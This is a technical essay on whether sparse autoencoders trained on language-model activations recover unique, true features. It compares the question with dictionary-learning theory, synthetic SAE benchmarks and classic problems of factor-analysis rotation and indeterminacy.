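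If only four of the six pairs occur (first with second, second with third, third with fourth, and fourth with first), the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) fit as well as the original components, with two active per sample. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) suggests that four well-chosen planes would be enough in a case like this, but this example shows that they are not if weights can be negative. Requiring non-negative weights would rule out this alternative, because it needs a negative weight to produce the sample (1, 2, 0) = 2·(1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0).

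Aharon and colleagues used this geometry to prove a general theorem in 2006. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) lists its conditions. Every possible support of size k must occur in at least k + 1 samples. Any k + 1 samples with the same support must span k dimensions, and any k + 1 samples with different supports must span k + 1. Both the true solution and the rival solution must meet these conditions, and both dictionaries must have a spark above 2k.

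Hillar and Sommer dropped every condition on the rival dictionary except that its codes also have at most k active components. By the pigeonhole principle, if the data contain enough samples with one support, the rival must use a single support for at least k of them. The components in the two supports then span the same subspace. If this happens for every support, the two dictionaries agree up to order and scale.

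*Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization* (Hu and Huang, 2023) avoids the need to cover every support. Its method chooses the dictionary with the smallest volume while limiting the sum of each component's absolute weights across the samples. The proof resembles the minimum-volume proof for minerals but uses a different version of the sufficiently scattered condition. The result places no limit on coherence, but it requires a square, invertible dictionary, which excludes overcomplete ones. Sun and Huang extended the approach to overcomplete dictionaries, with a stricter condition on the codes.

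The table shows these results for 4,096 components with 40 active. The last two rows give the smallest sample size at which each paper's probability bound guarantees anything.

| Result | Dictionary | Supports in the data | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | spark above 80, for both solutions | every possible support | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random weights | spark above 80, for the true solution | every possible support | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
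| Hu and Huang | 4,096 dimensions | each component active independently at random | 3.5 million |
| Sun and Huang | 768 dimensions | random sets of 40 | 1.1 billion |

No text collection could meet the first two requirements. The last may be feasible, since it is close to the billion tokens that Gerasimov and colleagues used for each SAE. The obstacle is the assumption about supports. Sun and Huang's model draws every set of components with equal probability and gives them positive and negative weights, but in language "labrador" never occurs without "dog". Their method also minimises a different loss from an SAE's, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the minimum of their loss.

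*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the smallest set of features that explains the data can be identified, up to a small error, even when the number of features is unknown. The proof assumes that each sample contains only a limited number of these features and that the table of codes is close to invertible in a suitable sense. This result also depends on properties of the true codes, which nobody can inspect in a language model.

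### A uniqueness theorem for exact TopK SAEs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to SAEs. They argue that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if three conditions hold:

1. Each code has at most k active latents.
2. Reconstruction is perfect on data with enough different supports.
3. If we decode any code with k active latents and encode the result, we get the same code back.

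The third condition implies that the spark is above 2k. If two codes gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both, which is impossible.

TopK SAEs meet the first condition by design, but the other two are much harder to meet. The version of the theorem Song and colleagues cite requires about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ samples at the size above, and the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 left around a tenth of the variance unexplained. Song and colleagues say that training encourages the third condition, but even perfect reconstruction would ensure it only for codes the encoder already produces, and the spark condition applies to every possible code with k active latents. The theorem describes an ideal case, so it can't be used to predict how well two real SAEs agree.

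#### Tests on artificial data

Song and colleagues measure agreement between two dictionaries by pairing their latents one to one to maximize the total absolute cosine, then averaging the absolute cosines over the pairs. They call this average the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). A second version compares a learned dictionary with the true one.

The first test had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active in each of 50,000 samples. The TopK SAE's average match to the true features was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. There are 560 possible supports, so each occurs about 90 times, and the random-weights theorem requires only four samples of each. The coherence guarantee would cover at most two active features here, which confirms that it can be too pessimistic.

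Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth came apart when the SAE had more latents than there were features:

| Latents | True features | Match with true features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents, several can match the same feature about equally well, and different runs use the spare ones differently. So low agreement between runs does not show that an SAE has missed the features.

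#### Why the figures for language models differ

Song and colleagues report an average of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Nelson and colleagues found almost the same average for dictionary directions on this model. Paulo and Belrose found that runs on the same model shared only 42% of their latents.

These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. Suppose 70% of pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and the rest have a cosine of 0.40. The average is 0.80, but only 70% of the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair had a cosine of 0.80, the average would be the same but all of them would pass. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder and the dictionary to assign the same partner, which lowers the count further. Their dictionary was also twice as wide.

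Song and colleagues also chose the training settings for each SAE that gave the highest agreement across three runs. Their score of 0.80 therefore reflects careful tuning, and other SAEs may score lower.

Rare latents matched their partners much less closely than common ones did. Latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated from 1 to 10 how closely the descriptions of paired latents agreed, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

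Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Gerasimov and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, found the reverse. The ReLU SAE of Song and colleagues had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average consistency. That may explain part of the difference, but nobody has compared the SAE types using the same settings and all three measures.

### Low loss without the true features

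An SAE can reach the lowest possible loss without learning any true features, so poor training is only one possible reason for runs to disagree. For example, a ReLU SAE with no sparsity penalty and at least 1,536 latents for 768 dimensions can use two latents for each entry of the activation vector, one for positive values and one for negative values. The reconstruction is perfect, but the latents only copy the original entries.

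Cui and colleagues analyse SAEs whose encoder and dictionary use the same directions. They prove that the true features give an optimal solution when inputs almost never contain more than one feature and no two features have a positive cosine similarity. The second condition is restrictive, because at most 1,536 directions in 768 dimensions can satisfy it.

They also show that such an SAE distorts the code when several features are active. With the three vectors at 120° and true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation, so no decoder could tell the two codes apart, but the SAE returns neither of them.

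For these denser inputs, the true directions are not optimal for a ReLU SAE with four latents in the plane, because the paired latents described above would have no error. Cui and colleagues claim that the true directions remain optimal, but correcting this strengthens their broader conclusion that minimising reconstruction error does not guarantee recovery.

As a remedy, they give more weight in the loss to activation entries that seem to represent fewer features. On Pythia-160M, this made descriptions of latents better at predicting when the latents are active, by an average of 3.8 percentage points across layers. This shows the latents were easier to describe, which is weaker evidence than a match with known features.

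#### Minima that trap training

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies an approximate loss that considers each feature on its own. This loss is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each feature correctly, and many dictionaries other than the true one can do that.

Training can also get stuck at a worse solution. In their example, two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). One latent is active for both and has the dictionary direction (0.5, 0.5). The other is never active, so it receives no training signal. The total error is 1, although a perfect solution exists. Changing only the dictionary cannot reduce the error, and neither can a small change to the encoder alone. Restarting unused latents can help training leave such a solution, and it lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B.

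The approximation is useful only when inputs rarely contain more than one feature. Tang and colleagues' own benchmark is outside that range, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and about 10 active per input. It still provides a test with known answers. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent matched it with a cosine above 0.95:

| SAE type (16,000 latents) | Features recovered | Average best match |
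|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 |

The ReLU result is barely better than the roughly 0.15 that 16,000 random directions would give. A result this close to chance may reflect a weak sparsity penalty, which would let the SAE reconstruct activations without finding features, so it is not good evidence that ReLU SAEs cannot find them.

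Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which pulls some latents towards known directions. Among features without anchors, this raised TopK recovery from 84.9% to 87.6%. On embeddings from CLIP, an image model, the average best match rose from 0.52 to 0.85 with only 30 anchors. For CLIP, they treated the average embedding of each image class as a "true" feature. If these averages resemble one another, a latent anchored to one class would partly match the others, so the gain may be less impressive than it looks.

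#### One latent for every input

An L1 penalty rules out the paired-latent solution in many cases, but it creates a different problem in very wide dictionaries. Since the dictionary directions have length one, the weights in a code add up to at least the length of the vector they produce, and to exactly that length only if all the active latents point the same way. The code with the lowest penalty for any activation is therefore a single latent that points directly at it.

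Dorrell shows that a sufficiently wide dictionary will have a latent for each direction that occurs in the data. Such a dictionary is optimal for the L1 loss but contains no reusable parts. This is another reason to expect features to keep splitting as SAEs get wider.

### Ordered latents

Two training runs can learn the same latents but list them in different orders. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) fixes the order by training the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on to reconstruct the activation. Matryoshka SAEs do this for only a few of these group sizes, so latents added between one size and the next can still swap places.

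Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the best ordered SAE should recover the true features from most to least common if the data have a unique sparse solution, the codes are non-negative and some features are more common than others. But the proof assumes that the best ordered solution also gives the best full reconstruction, which can fail because of hedging. The first latent alone is a very narrow dictionary, so tilting it slightly towards a feature that sometimes occurs with the one it represents lowers the ordered loss. The true dictionary is then not a minimum of that loss.

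The method can still help in practice. With 100 features in 80 dimensions and 5 active per input, ordered SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. Agreement between runs was 0.66 for ordered SAEs and 0.57 for ordinary SAEs.

The results on Gemma-2-2B were less clear. The order of the latents was more consistent than with Matryoshka SAEs, but their directions agreed less on average. The directions agreed better only among roughly the first 1,000 to 2,000 of the 4,096 latents. Rare features, which already varied most between runs, seem to benefit least.

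### Does a useful dictionary have to be unique?

Song and colleagues want researchers to treat agreement between runs as an essential measure of SAE quality. If latents change with every run, researchers have to interpret them again each time, and others cannot easily replicate a circuit built from them. Agreement also matters when a company publishes a dictionary trained on private data, because outsiders cannot check the latents against the data.

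Paulo and Belrose instead see SAE latents as a useful decomposition rather than a complete and universal list. Other researchers worry that a focus on stability would discourage exploration or distract from studying larger circuits. Song and colleagues accept that a single run can be useful for exploration, but reply that a stable decomposition is more useful and that circuits are hard to trust if their parts change from run to run.

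Their argument makes a convincing case for reporting agreement, but a less convincing one for maximising it. The artificial SAE with 160 latents matched the true features well although its runs agreed only moderately, so ranking by agreement would place it too low. Ranking by agreement can also place an SAE too high, because a sparsity level that is too low can produce the same wrong mixtures in every run.

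How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. An engineer who needs a latent that detects refusals can test it on labelled prompts, and doesn't need another run to produce the same latent. An auditor who concludes that a model has no concept of deception because no latent responds to it has weaker evidence, since another dictionary that fits equally well might contain such a latent.

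## Boxes of known size as a test of factor analysis

Psychologists have no list of true mental abilities, just as SAE researchers have no list of a language model's true features. Some psychologists therefore tested factor analysis on objects that anyone can measure. Raymond Cattell used the word "plasmode" for a data set whose underlying structure is known to its maker, whether it contains physical measurements or simulated numbers. Early plasmodes used boxes, bottles, balls and cups of coffee.

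### Thurstone's boxes

Louis Thurstone published the best-known example in 1947. R Documentation's *Correlation matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* quotes him as saying that his laboratory really did measure thirty boxes, despite the word "hypothetical" in its title. From each box's height h, length l and width w, he calculated 26 variables:

- the three dimensions themselves
- three products for each pair of dimensions, such as hl, h²l and hl²
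- a perimeter and a diagonal for each pair, such as 2h + 2l and √(h² + l²)
- two ratios for each pair, such as h/l and l/h
- the volume hlw and the diagonal through the box

Thurstone extracted three factors from the correlations between these variables and rotated them by hand until they matched height, length and width. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, obtained nearly the same loadings by computer. Some of them are:

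| Variable | Height factor | Length factor | Width factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.99 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| l | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| w | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| hl | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.01 |
| h²l | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| h/l | 0.75 | −0.83 | 0.01 |
| hlw | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Factor analysis assumes that every variable is a weighted sum of the factors, which is false for products and ratios. The method still worked because, over a limited range of sizes, a weighted sum of h and l approximates hl well.

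### Rotation to simple structure

Any rotation of the three factors reproduces the correlations equally well, so Thurstone needed another reason to prefer one. He looked for what he called simple structure, a table of loadings with many zeros in suitable places. For m factors, his rules were:

1. Every variable has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Every factor has at least m zeros.
3. For every pair of factors, several variables have a zero on one but not on the other.
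4. With four or more factors, several variables have zeros on both factors of any pair.
5. Few variables load on both factors of any pair.

Browne notes that m − 1 zeros per factor are enough to fix the factors if the loadings also meet certain rank conditions. The extra zeros make the solution more stable. The sufficiently scattered condition for minerals similarly requires each component to be absent from at least r − 1 samples, although those zeros are in the amounts rather than the loadings. The zeros in an SAE are likewise in the code, so a token corresponds to a test and a latent to a factor.

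#### What varimax looks for

Rotating by hand took weeks or months, so psychologists wanted a formula that a computer could minimise. A common one multiplies each variable's squared loadings for every pair of factors and adds up the products. A variable's sum is zero only if it loads on a single factor. Varimax, the most popular method, adds a term that penalises solutions in which one factor dominates, and keeps the factors uncorrelated. Oblique methods such as direct quartimin allow the factors to correlate, so they can usually produce a simpler table of loadings.

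These formulas favour tests that each measure one thing. Suppose three uncorrelated abilities A, B and C have equal variance, and each of three tests draws equally on two of them. The test of A and B has loadings of 0.71, 0.71 and 0, which gives a complexity of 0.25. Now replace the abilities with three false factors:

(2A + 2B − C)/3, (2A − B + 2C)/3 and (−A + 2B + 2C)/3.

These are also uncorrelated and have the same variance. Each test now loads 0.94 on one factor and 0.24 on each of the other two, which lowers its complexity to 0.10. The formula therefore selects the false factors, which resemble the false materials in the 60-to-40 mineral scene.

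Pure tests, which measure one ability each, favour the true factors, because their complexity rises from 0 to 0.30 under the false ones. The false factors therefore score better overall only when mixed tests outnumber pure ones by more than two to one. Thurstone's battery meets this condition in an idealised version where each variable loads equally on the dimensions it involves. The ratios, the volume and the diagonal through the box have the same complexity under either set of factors, which leaves fifteen mixed variables and three pure ones. Varimax also ranks the false factors higher, since both rotations spread the variance equally over the factors.

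#### Criteria that tolerate mixed tests

Geomin, a criterion Yates proposed in 1987, multiplies a variable's squared loadings on all m factors and takes the m-th root. The result is zero if any loading is zero, and Thurstone's first rule requires only one zero per variable. In the example, each test scores 0 with the true abilities and 0.14 with the false factors, so minimizing geomin correctly selects the true abilities. Browne adds 0.01 to each squared loading, because otherwise a single zero would make the variable's other loadings irrelevant.

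More recent sparse rotation methods minimize the sum of the absolute loadings, each raised to a power p of at most 1. With p = 1, the mixed tests in the example score 1.41 under both rotations, so a single pure test is enough to favor the true abilities. With p = 0.5, the true abilities are favored even without pure tests, because they score 1.68 per test and the other rotation scores 1.94. Lower powers can therefore handle more mixing, but they tend to create more local minima, where a search can get stuck.

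### The same wrong answer from a hundred starts

Browne tested several criteria on Thurstone's boxes, starting each from 100 random rotations. Infomax and minimum entropy, two of the criteria in the table, use measures from information theory.

| Criterion | Different solutions | Starts that found the dimensions | Did the best score identify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax | 1 | 0% | no |
| Direct quartimin (oblique) | 1 | 0% | no |
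| Minimum entropy (uncorrelated factors) | 2 | 56% | no |
| Infomax (oblique) | 6 | 12% | no |
| Geomin (oblique) | 4 | 16% | yes |

Varimax and direct quartimin gave the same wrong solution every time. Infomax and minimum entropy could find the dimensions but gave a better score to another solution. Browne concludes that in most cases he could pick the right solution only because he knew how Thurstone had made the data.

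Cureton and Mulaik's method gives more weight to variables it predicts are pure, meaning that they load on only one factor. With this weighting, every criterion recovered the boxes. Browne then built a simpler data set on which the method failed, although ordinary varimax solved it almost perfectly. Ten variables each loaded strongly on one of three uncorrelated factors, and two others loaded weakly on two factors each. The method gave the ten pure variables a weight of zero, so the two weak ones determined the rotation. As a result, four variables that should have loaded 0.90 on one factor loaded 0.52 on all three.

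On Holzinger and Swineford's 24 tests, by contrast, most criteria gave similar and satisfactory results. About two thirds of those tests load mainly on one factor each. When variables load on several factors, as the box measurements do, the criteria can give different or unsatisfactory results.

### Armstrong's metal blocks

Armstrong's (1967) *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* used another plasmode to criticise researchers who let a computer find their theories. Its fictional analyst, Tom Swift, knows nothing about geometry or metallurgy and receives 63 metal blocks. Armstrong created seven from each of nine metals. He drew thickness and width at random from 1 to 4 and length from 1 to 6, subject to thickness ≤ width ≤ length.

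Swift records eleven variables. Five are basic: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six, such as volume and weight, follow from these. He runs a principal component analysis and keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which leaves three. He then rotates them, keeping them uncorrelated, and interprets only loadings of about 0.70 or more:

| Swift's name | Loadings, ignoring sign |
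|---|---|
| Compactness | thickness 0.94, volume 0.93, surface area 0.86, width 0.74, weight 0.72, edge length 0.70 |
| Intensity | density 0.96, cost per pound 0.92 |
| Shortness | length 0.95, internal diagonal 0.88, cross-sectional area 0.74 |

Five basic properties generated the data, but the analysis found only three factors, and "compactness" merges two of the properties. Even so, every variable belongs to exactly one factor, and the three factors explain 90.7% of the variance. After adding nine physical properties such as hardness and melting point, Swift found five factors that explained almost 90% of the variance. He named them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

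Merged factors can also mislead Swift about new objects. Volume and surface area correlate at 0.97 in these blocks, so he might wrongly treat them as interchangeable in other objects. A cube with sides of 2 has the same surface area as a square plate 0.1 thick and about 3.37 wide, but about seven times the volume.

#### What a better analysis recovers

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's choices rather than factor analysis. They list six mistakes, including his use of the eigenvalue rule, uncorrelated factors and a cut-off for loadings. Armstrong's rules for generating the dimensions made thickness and width correlate at about 0.60, so forcing the factors to be uncorrelated contradicted the data.

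They repeated the analysis on a reconstruction of Armstrong's data. Parallel analysis indicated four factors. Direct quartimin, a rotation that lets factors correlate, then put thickness, width and length on separate factors, with loadings of 1.06, 1.02 and 1.06. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) Cross-sectional area, which is width times length, loaded 0.00 on the thickness factor, compared with 0.34 when they kept the factors uncorrelated.

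The number of factors seems to have mattered more than the type of rotation. Armstrong had already separated the three dimensions by keeping four components, even though he left them uncorrelated. The fourth component had an eigenvalue of only 0.55 and added 5 percentage points to the explained variance. A researcher satisfied with the 90.7% explained without it could easily leave it out.

Neither analysis separated density from cost per pound. Cost had only one variable of its own, and the two properties happened to be correlated across the nine metals. Preacher and MacCallum reasonably object that factor analysis needs several variables per factor, but an analyst who doesn't know the factors can't be sure of including enough variables for each. Thurstone's battery was much easier to analyze in this respect, because every dimension entered many variables and he knew how many factors to expect.

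Armstrong's main concern was that Swift had no theory to judge his results against. In a working-paper version, Armstrong admits that he and other analysts had often tried different combinations until the factors looked the way they wanted. He recommends writing down the expected number and type of factors before running the analysis.

### 16,384 known directions

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a much larger plasmode for SAEs, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features' directions are almost random, and the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. To make an artificial activation, a program determines which features are active, multiplies their directions by random strengths, and adds the results to a fixed offset.

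The features have several properties that cause trouble in language models:

- The most common features have a base frequency of 40% and the rarest 0.05%.
- Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 family trees. A child can be active only with its parent, and at most one of four siblings can be active at a time.
- A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
- Random correlations link features across the data set.

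On average, 34 features are active per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds each. They measured recovery by the average match between latents and true directions, calculated as in the tests by Song and colleagues. They also used F1 to measure how well each latent detects its best-matching feature.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, but had poor explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which subtract each chosen latent's contribution before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but poor recovery. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly and fell between these two. JumpReLU SAEs had recovered none of the features in the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, so their recovery of some features here suggests that training settings caused that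 failure.

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. The explained variance of the other SAEs then fell, but matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance while recovering the features less well. The flexible encoder of matching pursuit SAEs apparently uses accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

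Logistic regression probes, trained with the correct labels, detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.97. The information is therefore present in the activations, and overlap alone can't explain why SAEs do worse. But an SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of the 16,384 features its own latent, so some hedging is likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect SAEs to be too narrow for real models as well. The SAEs failed under these conditions, but the results don't separate the effect of the width from that of the training method.

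### Which scores track recovery

On a real language model, researchers have to use indirect scores, many of which are collected in a test suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked sparse probing, which uses a few latents to detect a known property, and two other scores on 35 SAEs trained on the artificial data:

- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents most important for recognising one category and checks that recognition of related categories doesn't suffer.
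- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** removes latents linked to a misleading cue and checks whether a biased classifier improves.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the average match with the true directions. As a control, Chanin tested features so rare that the SAEs weren't expected to learn them, where a good score should show no positive correlation. For sparse probing, the main column uses combinations of common and rare features, and the control uses combinations of rare ones.

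| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation | Correlation in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.55 | −0.29 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.82 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | not tested |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing is the only one of the three that works reasonably well, but it cannot distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single common features with over 99% accuracy, although the average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. At its usual setting of 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary with a perfect encoder below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

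Tests on Gemma-2-2B support these conclusions without relying on artificial data. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Scores also varied between runs on the same SAE. Over five repeats, the standard deviation of TPP with 50 latents was 23% of its mean, compared with 0.2% for a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5.

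Small improvements are still hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance would. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can improve while recovery gets worse, as with matching pursuit.

Automated interpretability scores how well a written description predicts when a latent is active. Chanin could not check this metric because artificial features have no meaning to describe. It is therefore unknown whether latents that are easier to describe, such as those of Cui and colleagues, are also closer to the true features.

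### What a failure on artificial data implies

Artificial data contain whatever their maker assumed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go. Some features may not be single directions. The maker's assumptions can affect the results. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard data, but L1 SAEs did best when the strengths of active features varied much more. In Chanin's tests, the correlation between SCR at its usual setting and the match with the true directions ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across variants of the data, though some of that range is noise.

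Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark sets a minimum standard. SAEs are built on the assumption that features are directions, which is true in this benchmark. If a method fails even here, there is little reason to expect it to work on real models, where the assumption may be false.

The reply is convincing only if the artificial problem is at least as easy as the real one in every respect that matters. It is at least as easy in that its features are linear, but they may overlap more than the features in a large model do. By the benchmark's own formula, even ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions would have nearest neighbours with an average cosine below 0.1. Real features might also have helpful structure that random directions lack. A failure on SynthSAEBench is a good reason to doubt a method but doesn't prove that the method would fail on a language model. Korznikov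 and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features in another artificial test, which might also be harder than the real problem.

A method's success on one data set proves even less than a failure. Varimax recovers clusters of pure tests but fails on Thurstone's boxes, while the Cureton–Mulaik weights do the reverse in Browne's examples. Testing either method on only one of these data sets would have been misleading.

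The benchmark reproduces patterns seen in real language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs reconstructing poorly but probing well. This is evidence that it captures something relevant, but the argument is partly circular. Researchers rely on sparse probing partly because it tracks recovery on the artificial data, and they trust the artificial data partly because it ranks SAEs similarly to sparse probing on real models.

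In *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices*, Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969) compared three ways of extracting factors on 54 simulated correlation matrices. They designed these matrices to resemble real data more closely than matrices computed from the factor model itself do.

A similar compromise for SAEs would be to add known directions to real activations. A researcher could add one direction on a random tenth of the tokens about dogs and another on all tokens about labradors, then check whether an SAE recovers both. She could check the SAE only against the directions she had added, but the rest of the data would come from the model.

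## The general factor of intelligence and its undetermined scores

In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained this with a single factor, general intelligence or g, which contributes to every test, plus a remainder specific to each test. He set out the full theory in a 1927 book, *The Abilities of Man*. Reviewing the book a year later, the statistician Edwin Wilson pointed out that even if we know every test's loading on g exactly, the tests do not determine anyone's g, because many different sets of g scores satisfy all of Spearman's equations.

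The scores, which correspond to an SAE's codes, remain undetermined even after the loadings are known. This problem is separate from the choice of rotation, because with a single factor there is nothing to rotate.

### Why the tests leave g open

Suppose five tests each load 0.6 on g. A pupil's standardised score on test j is

xⱼ = 0.6·g + eⱼ,

where the remainder eⱼ is uncorrelated with g and with the other remainders. The tests give five numbers per pupil, but each pupil has six hidden ones, g and the five remainders. Testing more pupils doesn't help, because every new pupil brings six more unknowns.

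The best linear estimate, ĝ, is a multiple of the pupil's total score. With p tests that all have the loading λ, its correlation ρ with g is given by

ρ² = pa/(1 + pa), where a = λ²/(1 − λ²).

For the five tests, ρ² is 0.74 and ρ is 0.86. The estimate can't itself be g, because its variance is 0.74 instead of 1. To build a variable that satisfies the model, we have to add the missing variance from somewhere else. Take any variable s that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with all five tests, such as a list of random numbers. Then define

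g₁ = ĝ + √(1 − ρ²)·s and g₂ = ĝ − √(1 − ρ²)·s.

Both have variance 1, correlate at 0.6 with every test and leave uncorrelated remainders, so we can't use the test scores to choose between them. Their correlation with each other is ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1. Louis Guttman showed in the 1950s that this is the lowest correlation two valid sets of scores can have.

For the five tests it is 0.48. A pupil with ĝ = 0.5 and s = 1 is one standard deviation above average on g₁ and almost exactly average on g₂. Longer batteries leave less room:

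| Tests with loading 0.6 | Correlation of ĝ with g | Share of g's variance left open | Lowest correlation between valid scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 26% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.97 |

Weaker tests leave more room. With five tests that load 0.4, the lowest correlation is slightly below zero.

The variable s can also be a real measurement. If reaction time were uncorrelated with all five tests, its correlation with g could still be anything from −0.51 to 0.51, depending on which valid g a researcher chose.

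### One uncertain factor or many possible factors

*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) reviews the long dispute over what this means. In the 1980s, David Bartholomew argued that psychologists had created the problem by treating g as a fixed unknown instead of a random variable. As a random variable, a pupil's g has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 before the tests, and mean ĝ and variance 1 − ρ² after them. For the pupil above, the mean after the tests is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.51, and Bartholomew saw nothing further to resolve.

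In 1996, Michael Maraun compared this view with an older one, in which g₁ and g₂ are two different variables that both meet the definition of g. He sided with the older view. The replies to his article were sharply divided.

The two sides agree on the mathematics, since the variance that Bartholomew reports as uncertainty is the same variance that comes from s. His answer is probably enough for a decision about one pupil, but it doesn't settle what g is. Psychologists name a factor by its loadings, and g₁ and g₂ have identical loadings. Peeters agrees that researchers should report the uncertainty but denies that this solves the problem, because ĝ still lacks the properties that g has in the model.

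#### More tests as a cure

In the 1930s, Piaggio showed that the undetermined part of g shrinks to zero as the number of tests grows without limit. In the example, the undetermined share with p tests is 1/(1 + 0.5625p), so doubling the number of tests in a long battery roughly halves it. Peeters extends this result to several correlated factors and to data that need not be normally distributed. For this to hold, the number of factors must stay finite, each factor must affect a fixed share of the tests, and the non-zero loadings must not shrink towards zero relative to the noise.

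With several factors, these conditions are not quite enough. The proof assumes that the loadings of different factors become nearly perpendicular as the battery grows, which need not happen. Suppose four tests measure only verbal skill, and every later test draws equally on verbal and numerical skill. Even an unlimited number of these later tests would determine only the sum of the two skills, not either skill by itself.

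This gap does not affect g, which is a single factor. But a long battery is a problem in practice, because the hundred tests in the table must share nothing except g, and any two vocabulary tests share more than that. Peeters concludes that the factor model may not suit traditional behavioural surveys and is better suited to data with hundreds or thousands of measured variables.

#### Thomson's model without a general factor

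Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that Spearman's correlations could arise without any general factor. Suppose a thousand small, independent causes affect test performance, and each test draws on a random 360 of them. Any two tests then share about 130 causes, so they correlate at about 130/360 = 0.36. A single factor with loadings of 0.6 would produce the same correlation, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Yet in a battery of five tests, only about six of the thousand causes affect every test, and in a battery of twenty, almost certainly none do.

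Adding tests doesn't help choose between the two models. In Thomson's model, the estimate of g approaches the total of all thousand causes as the battery grows. That total is well determined and may predict school results well, but it is not a single cause. Peeters argues that successful estimation justifies treating a factor as real when the model adequately describes how the data arose, but Thomson's example shows that correlations between tests can't establish that a model meets this condition.

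### Why the cure does not work for SAEs

The same shortage of measurements is more severe in an SAE. On Pythia-160M, 768 activation entries have to determine 4,096 weights. The model's design fixes the number of entries, and more text adds tokens but no further measurements of any one token. Reading several layers at once would add measurements, but each layer may also contain features of its own. The solution Peeters describes requires far more measurements than factors, which an overcomplete dictionary does not have.

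In an SAE, sparsity has to narrow down the possible codes instead. Requiring most of a code's entries to be zero rules out most of the codes that would reproduce an activation. Sparsity has the opposite effect in factor analysis, where the zeros are in the loadings. Peeters notes that sparse loadings make factor scores less determined, because fewer tests carry information about each factor.

#### A fixed dictionary with two sets of codes

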